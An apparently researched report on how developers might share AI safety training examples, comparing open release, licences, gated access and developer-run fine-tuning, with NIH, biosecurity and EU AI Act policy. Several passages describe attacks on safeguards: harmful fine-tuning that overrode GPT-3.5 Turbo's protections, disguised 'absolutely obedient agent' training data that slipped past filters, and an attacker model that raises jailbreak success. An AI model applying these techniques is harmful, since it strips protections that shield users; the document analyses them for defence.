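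In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft policy on controlled-access data and invited comments until 18 March 2026. The draft lists 11 types of human data that need controlled access, including individual-level clinical trial data. Its minimum standards for repositories include verifying each requester's identity and reviewing each request before granting access. Registration alone would not meet these standards, so NVIDIA's request for contact details wouldn't either.

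The draft doesn't mention generative models. Its closest proposal concerns imputation servers, which estimate the parts of a genome that a cheap genetic test did not measure. A researcher uploads the test results, and the server compares them with a reference panel built from other people's genomes and returns the completed data without revealing the panel. NIH currently allows this only in limited cases. It asked whether approved users should be able to run their own servers if they protect the panel from attacks and a federal agency funds or operates the server. A hospital could similarly let other hospitals send requests to its model while keeping the weights to itself.

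NIH (2026) published 142 comments on the draft. The Global BioData Trust, an advocacy group, wanted consent forms to cover AI training and later reuse of the model. Vivli warned that the cost of meeting NIH's standards could discourage independent repositories from accepting NIH-funded data. The American Medical Informatics Association asked NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments, according to its own summary of its comments (AMIA, 2026).

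NIH still has not issued a final policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, shows the draft as under consideration. NIH doesn't seem to have issued the promised guidance on generative models either, so the temporary pause has lasted more than 20 months.

### Letting code in and checked results out

A secure research environment is supposed to let researchers use data without receiving a copy. They run their code where the data is held, and staff check anything the researchers want to take away. A checker can look at a table of average blood pressures and see that it contains no patient records.

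Nobody can tell by reading a model's weights whether they contain restricted data. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. If a safety example is 2 kilobytes, a set of 10,000 is 20 megabytes, so the model file has room for about 700 copies of the set. Ordinary training would store far less, but a dishonest user could deliberately hide data in the weights, much as the people selling UK Biobank records seem to have exported them as results.

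UK LLC (2025), the policy of a British research environment for data from long-term population studies, bans researchers from taking any AI model out "under any circumstances", whatever its type or purpose, because its weights may contain information about participants. Researchers can bring in a model, including one that someone else has trained, if it fits their approved project. They can also share their code with other researchers inside the environment.

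Vivli (2025) issued less strict rules on the same day as the NIH notice. Researchers can export "traditional" machine-learning models, such as decision trees, that have passed a review, but not deep learning or generative models, which would include anything the hospital might want to fine-tune. Any model they bring in must be untrained or trained only on anonymised data. Most language models would probably not meet this condition because their pre-training text includes web pages about real people.

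Vivli's list of model types is a poor guide to how much a model reveals. K-nearest neighbours, which Vivli permits, makes predictions about a new patient by looking up the most similar patients in the training data, so a standard version contains the training patients' records. Vivli prohibits a small neural network that predicts a single number, even though it might reveal much less. The later review may well catch patient records in a permitted model, but it can't help when a less revealing model is prohibited.

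Other environments judge each model separately. HIC, a health data service at the University of Dundee, checks that the user understands the risks, reviews the trained model technically, and may still refuse to release it. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure for such decisions, from project design to model release, and assigns responsibilities to researchers and output checkers in each phase. This takes more work than a ban, but it is the only one of these approaches that could let the hospital leave with a language model.

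A secure environment also has to enforce its own rules. In its comment to NIH, the Global BioData Trust cited a December 2025 audit of All of Us, an NIH programme that has enrolled more than 832,000 Americans. The auditors found no controls to stop users downloading detailed participant data, even though the programme's policies prohibit this.

### When the danger is what the model learned

NIH, Vivli and UK LLC restrict models trained on their data because the models might reveal records. A model trained on data about dangerous viruses can be a problem even if it never reproduces a record, because it may have learned how to make a virus more harmful.

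*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) describes early evidence of this from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, from the training data, and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Researchers then fine-tuned it on human-infecting viruses. It became better at predicting the sequences of human-infecting viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The fine-tuned model could pass a test for leaked training data despite having these new abilities.

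Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose sorting new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | nothing covered by the higher levels (most biological data) | anyone | none required |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | users under managed access | access logs, download limits, detection of unusual behaviour |
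| BDL-2 | how viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive or avoid detection | users with accredited identities | the above, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | what makes viruses likely to infect humans more transmissible, more virulent or harder to treat | users with approval for the specific use | the above, plus a secure research environment and decoy data |
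| BDL-4 | how to enhance potential pandemic viruses beyond their known natural forms | users who pass screening in advance | the above, plus facial recognition and a record of where data came from |

They would ban exporting the weights of models trained inside a secure environment if the training data included "high-hazard content". They don't say which levels this means, but only BDL-3 and BDL-4 require such an environment, so the ban presumably applies to those two. Researchers could still take out results that had been checked for dangerous sequences or usable laboratory instructions. Some models could also be released after safety tests, with conditions on their use.

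The levels are a preliminary proposal, based on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities come from data on what a virus does, such as how well a variant binds to human cells. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If those predictions are accurate enough for dangerous viruses, a model could acquire BDL-4 abilities from BDL-1 data, which researchers could download under fairly light controls.

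They also want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, because they think NIH is too close to the researchers it funds to police them. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, get a review within a guaranteed time, and be able to appeal. These proposals respond to complaints about NIH's genomic data committees, which can take months to decide and whose decisions are hard to challenge. Gated alignment data would raise a similar conflict of interest if the developer alone decided who got them.

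The proposal covers only newly created data, so sequences that are already public would stay public. Policymakers would also lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

### What the strict rule would mean for the hospital

Suppose the developer copies the NIH rule and treats any model trained on its gated safety examples as a derivative. The hospital could train its discharge-letter model and use it on the wards, but it could not publish the weights or give a copy to a hospital without approval. If an outside contractor runs the hospital's computers, the contractor would probably need approval too.

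The ban on publishing would barely affect this hospital, which would need to keep the model private anyway because its letters contain patients' medical histories. The ban would be much harder on someone like Pongsasit, who fine-tuned a Nemotron model on safety data in order to share the model, or on a company that sells fine-tuned models for customers to run themselves.

Having to delete the model when the project closes would hurt the hospital more. A research project ends with a paper, but a hospital will want to keep writing discharge letters indefinitely. It would have to keep renewing its approval, and if the developer refused or went out of business, the hospital would lose the model. UK Biobank's months-long closure shows the risk of depending on this kind of permission. The hospital could keep a backup model trained without the gated examples, but it would then have to test and maintain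 both.

It's also unclear where the restriction would end. If the hospital fine-tunes its model again next year on new letters, the new version still has weights shaped by the gated examples. The NIH notice covers generative models and their parameters, but it doesn't settle whether text that a model generates counts too. If that text does count, a second model trained on it might be a derivative, and perhaps so would the discharge letters.

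Many fine-tuners would avoid these restrictions by not applying for the data. They would have the model generate its own examples, or download a public collection that might be as poor as BeaverTails. A rule meant to protect safety data could therefore lead some hospitals to use worse safety data, and the developer would be running an application process for very few users.

### Why a leaked refusal is different

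The case for the NIH rule depends on how much harm a leak would do. People can't change their genomes, and a leak can also expose their relatives. But if the hospital's model leaks the reply about the sleeping tablets, it reveals only what the hospital trained it to tell anyone who asks, which is that nobody should take a second tablet without asking a pharmacist.

The developer of an open-weight model has usually already released a derivative of the same data, because the model that anyone can download was trained on the full safety set. The hospital's version has had extra training on 1,000 of those examples, which is about 2.3% of the set if it has 44,091 examples, like the one NVIDIA published. The extra training may make those examples easier to recover from the hospital's model than from the original. But it would be odd to let everyone download the original and make the hospital delete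 its own model because of 2.3% of the data.

This argument fails if the developer never trained a released model on the gated examples. The developer might have written them for a closed model, or held them back because they contain hazardous details or working attacks.

A more reasonable rule would therefore restrict the trained model only if its training data included hazardous material. The hospital could keep and share a model trained on examples about medicines and passwords, subject to its own duties to patients. Someone who trained a model on examples about enhancing pathogens would have to leave the weights in a secure environment, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose. Anyone releasing such a model would first need to test what it can do as well as what it has memorised.

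The main practical difficulty is separating hazardous examples from safe ones. If one hazardous example slips into the hospital's 1,000, the rule, applied literally, would restrict the whole model. Because the hospital has no experts in virology or computer intrusion, the developer should check the examples before sending them and bear the consequences of its mistakes. If the developer finds a hazardous example later, it could test whether the hospital's model reproduces or uses it before demanding that the hospital delete anything.

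Developers may also want the strict rule for commercial reasons. A competitor could obtain the examples by applying for access, fine-tune a model on them and publish it, and others could then recover some of the examples. A contract could address this more directly by forbidding users to publish the examples or train a model in order to pass them on. To help detect violations, the developer could add a few different invented requests to each applicant's copy. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest similar watermarks and decoys for pathogen data. If a public model completes one applicant's invented request, the data probably came from that applicant's copy, though further fine-tuning might remove this evidence.

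### A repository with two levels of access

*Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone might run such a system. It describes a central store of de-identified health records for training AI tools. The US health department commissioned the work but has not adopted it as an official position. A committee would assign each dataset to one of two tiers based on its privacy risk, sensitivity and potential for misuse. Anyone could use the low-risk data in the first tier. The second tier would require a data use agreement that limits the purpose, forbids redistribution and sets a date after which the user can no longer keep the data.

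Safety examples would fit this structure fairly well. Everyday requests with safe replies could go in the open tier, and working attacks or specialist material could go in the controlled one. The most hazardous examples would need a third tier that nobody can download from. Ryan and colleagues mention secure analysis environments only as an optional feature. That makes sense for medical records, but it would be too weak a safeguard for instructions on enhancing a virus.

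Frequent users such as the hospital could sign one master agreement and add each new dataset with a short amendment, instead of renegotiating whenever the developer released a new model. The committee would include clinicians and patients as well as AI researchers, publish its decisions, and review access logs, violations and appeals at least once a year. The repository could also hold synthetic datasets, as long as it first labels them, explains how they were generated and compares them with the real data. For alignment data, the equivalent would be generated safety examples that the developer has checked against its own examples.

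The access rules limit sharing and retention of the data but don't mention models trained on it. Someone who adapted the framework for safety examples would have to fill this gap. Otherwise, a hospital's lawyers might reasonably assume the limits also cover the model and tell the hospital to delete it on the same date as the files. One sentence in the agreement could prevent this by requiring the hospital to delete its copy of the examples by the agreed date but letting it keep the trained model unless the developer had marked any of the examples as hazardous.

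## Comparing open release, licences, gated access and training by the developer

How a developer shares its safety examples determines who can refuse the hospital access, what the hospital receives and what the developer can do about misuse. Researchers have already shared safety data through open release, non-commercial licences and gated access. There is less public information about the fourth option, in which the developer runs the fine-tuning and adds the examples itself.

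### Open release

NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, a dataset of about 33,000 interactions with safety labels, is a typical open release. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) lists the dataset's licence as Creative Commons BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the data if they credit the source and indicate what they changed.

Now that NVIDIA has published the data, it no longer decides who can use them. The hospital could download the examples today, delete those that don't suit its wards, and test whether the rest protect its model. If it found mistakes, it could publish a corrected version.

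The licence doesn't forbid harmful uses, and NVIDIA can't revoke it for people who follow its terms. If a dangerous laboratory protocol slips into a release like this, the developer can delete its own copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the data can keep and share theirs.

*WildTeaming at Scale* introduced another open collection, WildJailbreak, because frontier developers kept their own safety training data closed. The paper studied how ordinary chatbot users had got past safeguards without anyone asking them to. According to Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI*, WildJailbreak has 262,000 training examples.

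### A licence without a gate

BeaverTails, the collection that made several models less safe, has a Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 licence (*BeaverTails*, 2023). Anyone may download and adapt the data, but not for purposes aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment. A public hospital that trains a model for its own wards would probably comply. The case of a private hospital that bills its patients is less clear, and a company that sells fine-tuned models to hospitals would need separate permission.

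This condition does little against misuse. It would allow someone to train a malicious model on the unsafe replies and give it away, but would bar a company from using the safe replies to protect hospitals' models. The BeaverTails researchers acknowledge that people could use the data to train harmful assistants. They condemn such use, but the licence they chose gives them no right to stop it.

A developer could write its own licence banning harmful uses, but it would have to detect violations, and published models don't come with a reliable record of their training data. Copyright is also a weak basis for enforcement. A Creative Commons licence applies only where copyright law would otherwise require permission, and some countries let people copy texts for data analysis without permission. The US Copyright Office doesn't recognise copyright in text that a model wrote without enough human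 contribution, and developers now produce many of their safety examples that way. A developer that wants enforceable conditions is better off with a contract that each user accepts before downloading the data.

### Gates with and without a reviewer

Some gated datasets require users only to accept the terms. *Berkeley Open Extended Reality Recordings 2023 (BOXRR-23)* (2023) describes a dataset of 4.7 million motion recordings of people using virtual-reality headsets and similar devices. Researchers get access automatically once they accept a non-commercial licence and an agreement not to try to identify the people recorded. This causes almost no delay and gives the university a contract to enforce, but a dishonest applicant can get the data just by agreeing to the terms.

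Ai2 planned something similar for WildGuardMix, which it describes as 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories. *WildGuard* (2024) warned that the data could help people create harmful content and proposed releasing them behind terms of agreement. However, Ai2 also used examples from WildGuard's training set in OLMo 2's post-training data, which it publishes, so restricting access to WildGuardMix can't protect those examples.

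A developer can also pass on some of the benefit of restricted examples by training a guard model on them and releasing the guard model. In the WildGuard paper, Tulu 2, an older Ai2 chat model, complied with 79.8% of 2,000 disguised harmful requests. With WildGuard filtering the requests and replies, the rate fell to 2.4%. Training Tulu 2 on WildJailbreak instead brought it down to 2.3%, so the filter worked about as well as the safety examples. The test requests also came from WildJailbreak, so both rates are probably lower than they would be on other requests.

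Gated access is stricter when a person reads the applications. *EA-Graph* (2026), a paper on a memory system for AI coding agents, publishes the design of its evaluation testbed but releases the answers only to people who give the corresponding author a good reason. Each copy contains a different marker string to help trace leaks. Reviewing requests by hand is sensible and takes little work when there are only a handful a year. But applicants depend on the judgement of one academic, who might also change jobs or stop answering email.

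### Public, gated and withheld parts of one project

*DACE*, which trains one model to rewrite harmful requests and another to refuse them, uses several levels of access. The researchers publish the defender's weights, the training code and the edited attack prompts. They share the full archive of attacks only under an agreement not to misuse it, and they do not release the attacker's weights.

The results support withholding the attacker. Its attacks succeeded 67.7% of the time on average against four models it had not trained with, up from 33.5% before training. Against two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, training raised the success rate of a single rewritten request by less than two percentage points. But when the attacker ran inside automated search programs, which keep revising a request, the gain was 4 to 11 points. A model that can produce new attacks is therefore probably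 more dangerous than a fixed list of old ones, which developers can train their models to refuse.

Withholding the weights may only delay misuse, because someone could follow the published method to train another attacker. The researchers trained theirs on a single machine with eight A100 processors. The full archive would give an imitator a head start, and the agreement that protects it looks weak because the project's ethics statement names neither a reviewer nor a penalty.

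Fine-tuners can benefit without seeing the archive by starting from the defender. The Qwen2.5 7B version gave unsafe replies to 6.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, down from 70.1% before training. The guard model that graded these replies also supplied rewards during training, so the true improvement is probably smaller. Fine-tuning the defender on discharge letters might also undo some of that improvement.

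### Training by the developer

*Mimicking User Data* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) studied how a fine-tuning provider could add safety examples itself. In the paper's set-up, the provider also filters harmful examples out of the customer's dataset before training.

Eiras and colleagues found that ordinary customers who trained on well-defined tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, were unlikely to end up with a harmful model by accident. The hospital shouldn't rely on this, since the *DataRx* experiments found a lot of accidental damage at higher learning rates. Eiras and colleagues were more concerned about malicious customers, who could rewrite harmless questions as orders to an "absolutely obedient agent", with answers that begin by promising to obey. Training on these examples weakened the safeguards, although the filter did not flag them.

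The proposed remedy resembles one that Xiao and colleagues tested. The provider rewrites its safety examples in the style of the customer's data before mixing them in. This reduced harmful replies more than safety examples in their usual format did, and the model did about as well on the customer's task. A service could do the rewriting automatically for every customer, which would be an advantage over giving a hospital the examples and leaving it to work out how to adapt them.

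This was an experiment, and customers of commercial services can't easily tell whether a provider does the same. Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added safeguards to their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini but couldn't confirm it. The hospital should ask a provider whether it adds safety examples, roughly how many, and how they affect wrongful refusals. Otherwise, if the model starts refusing nurses' questions about overdoses, the hospital won't know whether its own letters or the provider's additions caused the refusals.

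Developers have the most control when they do the training themselves, because they can reject a dataset, change the mix or shut the model down. They can still fail to stop a determined customer. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that training on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20, overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Between 10 and 100 examples without openly harmful content also worked. The brief concludes that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and adding safety examples to every training job should make these attacks harder, but the developer would still need to test each finished model.

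The hospital will probably object most to sending its patients' letters to the developer. It also becomes dependent on the service, because it can't take its fine-tuned copy elsewhere if the developer raises the price or retires the model.

### Documentation that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their training data but not to hand them over. Article 53(1)(b) covers providers of general-purpose AI models, including the developers of most large chat models. They must give organisations that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Under an annex to the Act, this must include, at a minimum, the type and origin of the training data and the provider's methods of curating them. Developers may protect their trade secrets when providing this information.

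A developer could probably meet this requirement for its safety data with a short paragraph. The developer might explain that it generated the examples with a language model, filtered them with a classifier and had people check a sample. The Act also requires a public summary of the training content, but this summary is meant to be broad rather than technically detailed.

Many open-weight developers don't even have to give the hospital the documentation. The Act exempts them from Article 53(1)(b) if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which are generally the most capable ones. Exempt developers still have to publish the summary. So people who train downloaded weights on their own machines may have the weakest right to information about the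 developer's safety examples, even though they need those examples most.

Documentation can't replace the examples. The BeaverTails paper is fairly open about its dataset, reporting that 70 crowdworkers with similar cultural backgrounds labelled the data and that some of the 14 harm categories, such as child abuse and animal abuse, have too few examples. A hospital could read this and still not learn that a random sample of the data might triple its model's harmful score. To find that out, it would need to inspect the examples or train on them.

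More specific documentation would help. If a developer listed the topics in its safety set, with the number of refusals and careful answers for each, the hospital could see where its own examples leave gaps. A report on how much the safety set overlaps with common safety tests would help the hospital interpret its test results. Neither document would reveal any examples, and the law doesn't seem to require either.

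### When a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, which would make the fine-tuner a provider with its own duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this: the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The fine-tuner's duties then cover only the modification and include documenting the new training data. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

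The hospital is far below the threshold. If it trained an Olmo 3 model for three passes over 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, it would process 300 million tokens, or about 0.005% of the 5.9 trillion in the largest Olmo 3 pre-training run. For a given model, the computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the hospital would have to train on more than 6,000 times as many tokens to count as a provider.

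This exempts nearly all fine-tuners from the law, but computing power is a poor measure of lost safety behaviour. Training on the ten examples that overrode GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards took very little computing power. The threshold makes more sense as a rough measure of whether someone has given the model substantial new abilities.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers how the EU and the UK could deal with this gap. Governments could regulate fine-tuners directly, for example by requiring them to test modified models for dangerous new abilities and report incidents. This would put the duty on whoever changes the model. But fine-tuners range from individuals to large corporations all over the world, and small ones would find the duties hardest to meet.

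Governments could instead require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, by building in safeguards or limiting what fine-tuners can change. Developers usually have more money and expertise, but they can't foresee every modification, and some might respond by restricting harmless ones. A lighter approach would combine voluntary guidance with clearer rules on how existing liability law applies to fine-tuners. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both developers and fine-tuners, and say any rules for developers should include some protection against risky modifications. They would regulate fine-tuners only where fine-tuning could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

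They also point out that fine-tuners may be unable to find and reduce risks without access to the underlying model or information about it. This is a good argument for sharing safety data, because it would be unfair to make the hospital responsible for preserving safeguards it knows nothing about. A government could require developers to give fine-tuners a workable way to preserve safety behaviour. The developer could choose to provide a set of examples, a tested program for generating them or a fine-tuning service. A regulator could check the result by fine-tuning the model on a few standard tasks and measuring its harmful score. This rule would restrict fine-tuners less than limits on what they may change, and developers would not have to publish their original data if another option worked as well.

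### Illustration: one hospital and 200,000 safety examples

The numbers in this example are made up, but they show how the options differ. The hospital now has 90,000 letters and needs 10,000 safety examples, which keeps the mixing ratio at 0.1. The developer of its open-weight model has 200,000 examples in three groups:

- 170,000 ordinary examples, such as the one about the sleeping tablets
- 26,000 preference pairs in which the rejected reply is harmful
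- 4,000 examples that contain specialist hazards, such as laboratory protocols.

The hospital needs 10,000 examples, which is less than 6% of the 170,000 ordinary ones, so it can get them all from that set. With open release, or a licence that permits the hospital's use, it can search the whole set and favour examples about medicines, self-harm and patient records. With gated access, it receives the 10,000 that the developer approves. If the developer does the training, the developer picks the examples and the hospital can only describe its wards.

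The preference pairs matter only if the hospital wants to use preference training, perhaps to repair its model after training on the letters. For supervised training, the developer can delete the rejected replies and treat the rest as ordinary examples. Publishing the complete pairs would probably add little risk if they concern everyday harms. If the developer still prefers a licence or a gate, the hospital may need only the prompts and good replies. Its fine-tuned model will presumably answer some of those prompts unsafely, and the hospital can use those answers as the rejected replies. If the developer runs the training, it can use the complete pairs without sending them to anyone.

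The hospital has no use for the specialist hazards. Open release and a licence would both put them online, so neither is acceptable for this part of the data. Gated access might work for a few specialists in a secure research environment. The developer could include some of the hazards when it trains the hospital's model, and a random selection of 10,000 examples from the full set would contain about 200 of them. But the developer would then have to keep the weights itself, in case the model reproduced parts of a protocol.

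Another option for this group is to edit out the restricted details. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biological information, plans to publish descriptions of its 24 scenarios with placeholders in place of those details. Outsiders can use the descriptions to check the test's design. It is much less certain that a model trained on examples with placeholders would learn to refuse to provide real protocols.

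All of this assumes the developer can tell the groups apart. Suppose it misses 1% of the specialist hazards, leaving 40 among the ordinary examples. Open release or a licence would make all 40 public. If the hospital got a random 10,000 examples through gated access, its copy would contain two or three of them. But if 50 applicants each got a different random 10,000, about 38 of the 40 would end up in somebody's copy. The developer can avoid this by preparing one standard set of 10,000 and giving it to everyone.

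Gates also get weaker as more people pass through them. If each approved applicant has a 2% chance of leaking the data, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among 50 applicants is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With five applicants, it is about 10%. Gated access is therefore a reasonable way to protect hazardous examples that a few specialists need, but it works poorly for keeping ordinary examples secret when several hundred hospitals have access to them.

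The options also affect how well the hospital can interpret a safety test. Suppose 300 of a test's 1,000 prompts closely match ordinary examples, and the model fails 2% of those and 20% of the rest. The measured failure rate is then 14.6%. The developer already trained the original model on all the examples, so the problem exists however it shares them. With the full ordinary set, the hospital can find all 300 prompts, set them aside and get the true 20%. With a random sample of 10,000 examples, it would find only about 18 of the prompts, and removing those would raise the result to just 14.8%. If the developer does the training, the hospital can't find any. With either the sample or training by the developer, the hospital needs an overlap report from the developer.

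The table below shows how the hospital would fare if the developer shared only the ordinary examples:

| | Open release | Licence | Gated access | Training by the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | developer, once | developer sets the terms, hospital judges whether it complies | developer or a panel, for each request | developer, for each training job |
| What the hospital gets | all 170,000 examples | all 170,000 examples | 10,000 examples | use of a trained model |
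| Likely delay | none | a week or so for a legal check | months, if it works like Vivli | days to train, but perhaps months to get permission to send the letters |
| Stray hazardous examples that get out | 40, to everyone | 40, to everyone | two or three per applicant | none, if the developer keeps the weights |
| Overlapping test prompts the hospital can find | 300 | 300 | about 18 | none |
| May the hospital publish its model? | yes | depends on the terms | depends on the agreement | no, it doesn't have the weights |
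| What the developer can do about misuse | almost nothing | sue, if it finds out | refuse further access or sue | reject the data or shut down the model |
| Most likely failure | a mistake becomes permanent | people ignore the terms | delay, or a leak by an approved user | the hospital can't see or correct the safety examples |

The row on publishing covers only the safety examples, not the patients' letters. With gated access, the answer depends mainly on whether the developer copies the NIH rule on data derivatives.

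### Who should review requests

If the developer has already checked the ordinary examples, nobody needs to review individual requests for them. Requests for other examples do need review, and the developer knows the data best, but it may have commercial reasons to refuse. It might turn down a hospital that is also testing a rival's model, or a researcher who has criticised its safety record.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) deals with a similar conflict of interest in research papers. It proposes that researchers publish their evidence unless doing so would create a material risk, and show any risky evidence to a confidential panel or an approved independent auditor instead. It also predicts that some researchers will classify evidence as too sensitive to publish just to avoid the work of publishing it, and that others will understate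 how sensitive their evidence is.

An auditor would find ordinary examples that were wrongly restricted much more easily than hazardous ones that were wrongly cleared for release. If ordinary examples made up a third of the restricted group, a random sample of 100 would contain about 33 of them. But if 40 hazardous examples were mixed in with 170,000 ordinary ones, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 21% chance of including one. Independent auditors are therefore well suited to checking whether a developer is withholding too much. To catch hazardous examples before release, the developer needs specialists and automated searches that cover the whole set.

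The decisions should also change over time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a form of delayed release in which researchers immediately announce that restricted material exists and why they are holding it back, then publish it once the risk has fallen. This would suit prompts that get past a model's safeguards, because these prompts become much less dangerous after the developer fixes the weakness. The release checklist in *CIPHER* (2026) calls for a new decision when AI capabilities, policies or forms of misuse change. It also requires a contact for reporting problems, so a hospital that finds a stray protocol could tell the developer quickly.

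### Who pays, and who might be shut out

Checking data before release is a one-time expense, whereas a gate costs money for as long as it operates. If a reviewer checks 60 examples an hour and costs $100 an hour, checking all 170,000 ordinary examples by hand would take about 2,800 hours and cost $283,000. Checking one standard set of 10,000 would take 167 hours and cost about $17,000. If each application to a gate takes ten hours of staff time at the same rate, 200 applications a year would cost $200,000 annually, on top of any data checking.

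A developer could charge $1,000 per application to cover the cost of running gated access. A hospital could easily pay this, but the fee could easily stop a hobbyist such as Pongsasit, who shares a fine-tuned model free of charge. The paperwork might be a bigger obstacle than the fee. Data use agreements usually need an institution's signature, and an individual or a three-person company may have nobody who can negotiate one. A non-commercial licence would exclude the small company but not the hobbyist.

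Training by the developer involves less paperwork for customers who don't handle sensitive data, and the safety examples add little to the cost. At a mixing ratio of 0.1, they increase the number of training examples by 11%. But it's only available for models whose developer runs a service, and it doesn't help people who chose an open-weight model because they wanted to train and keep it themselves.

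Small fine-tuners would benefit most from a standard set of 10,000 checked, ordinary examples that anyone can download. The set would cost about $17,000, which the developer could reasonably pay, and publishing it would reveal much less to competitors than publishing the full collection. The developer should choose the examples to cover as many topics as possible, because a random selection would leave out most of the rare topics. Fine-tuners with unusual needs could still apply for more examples.
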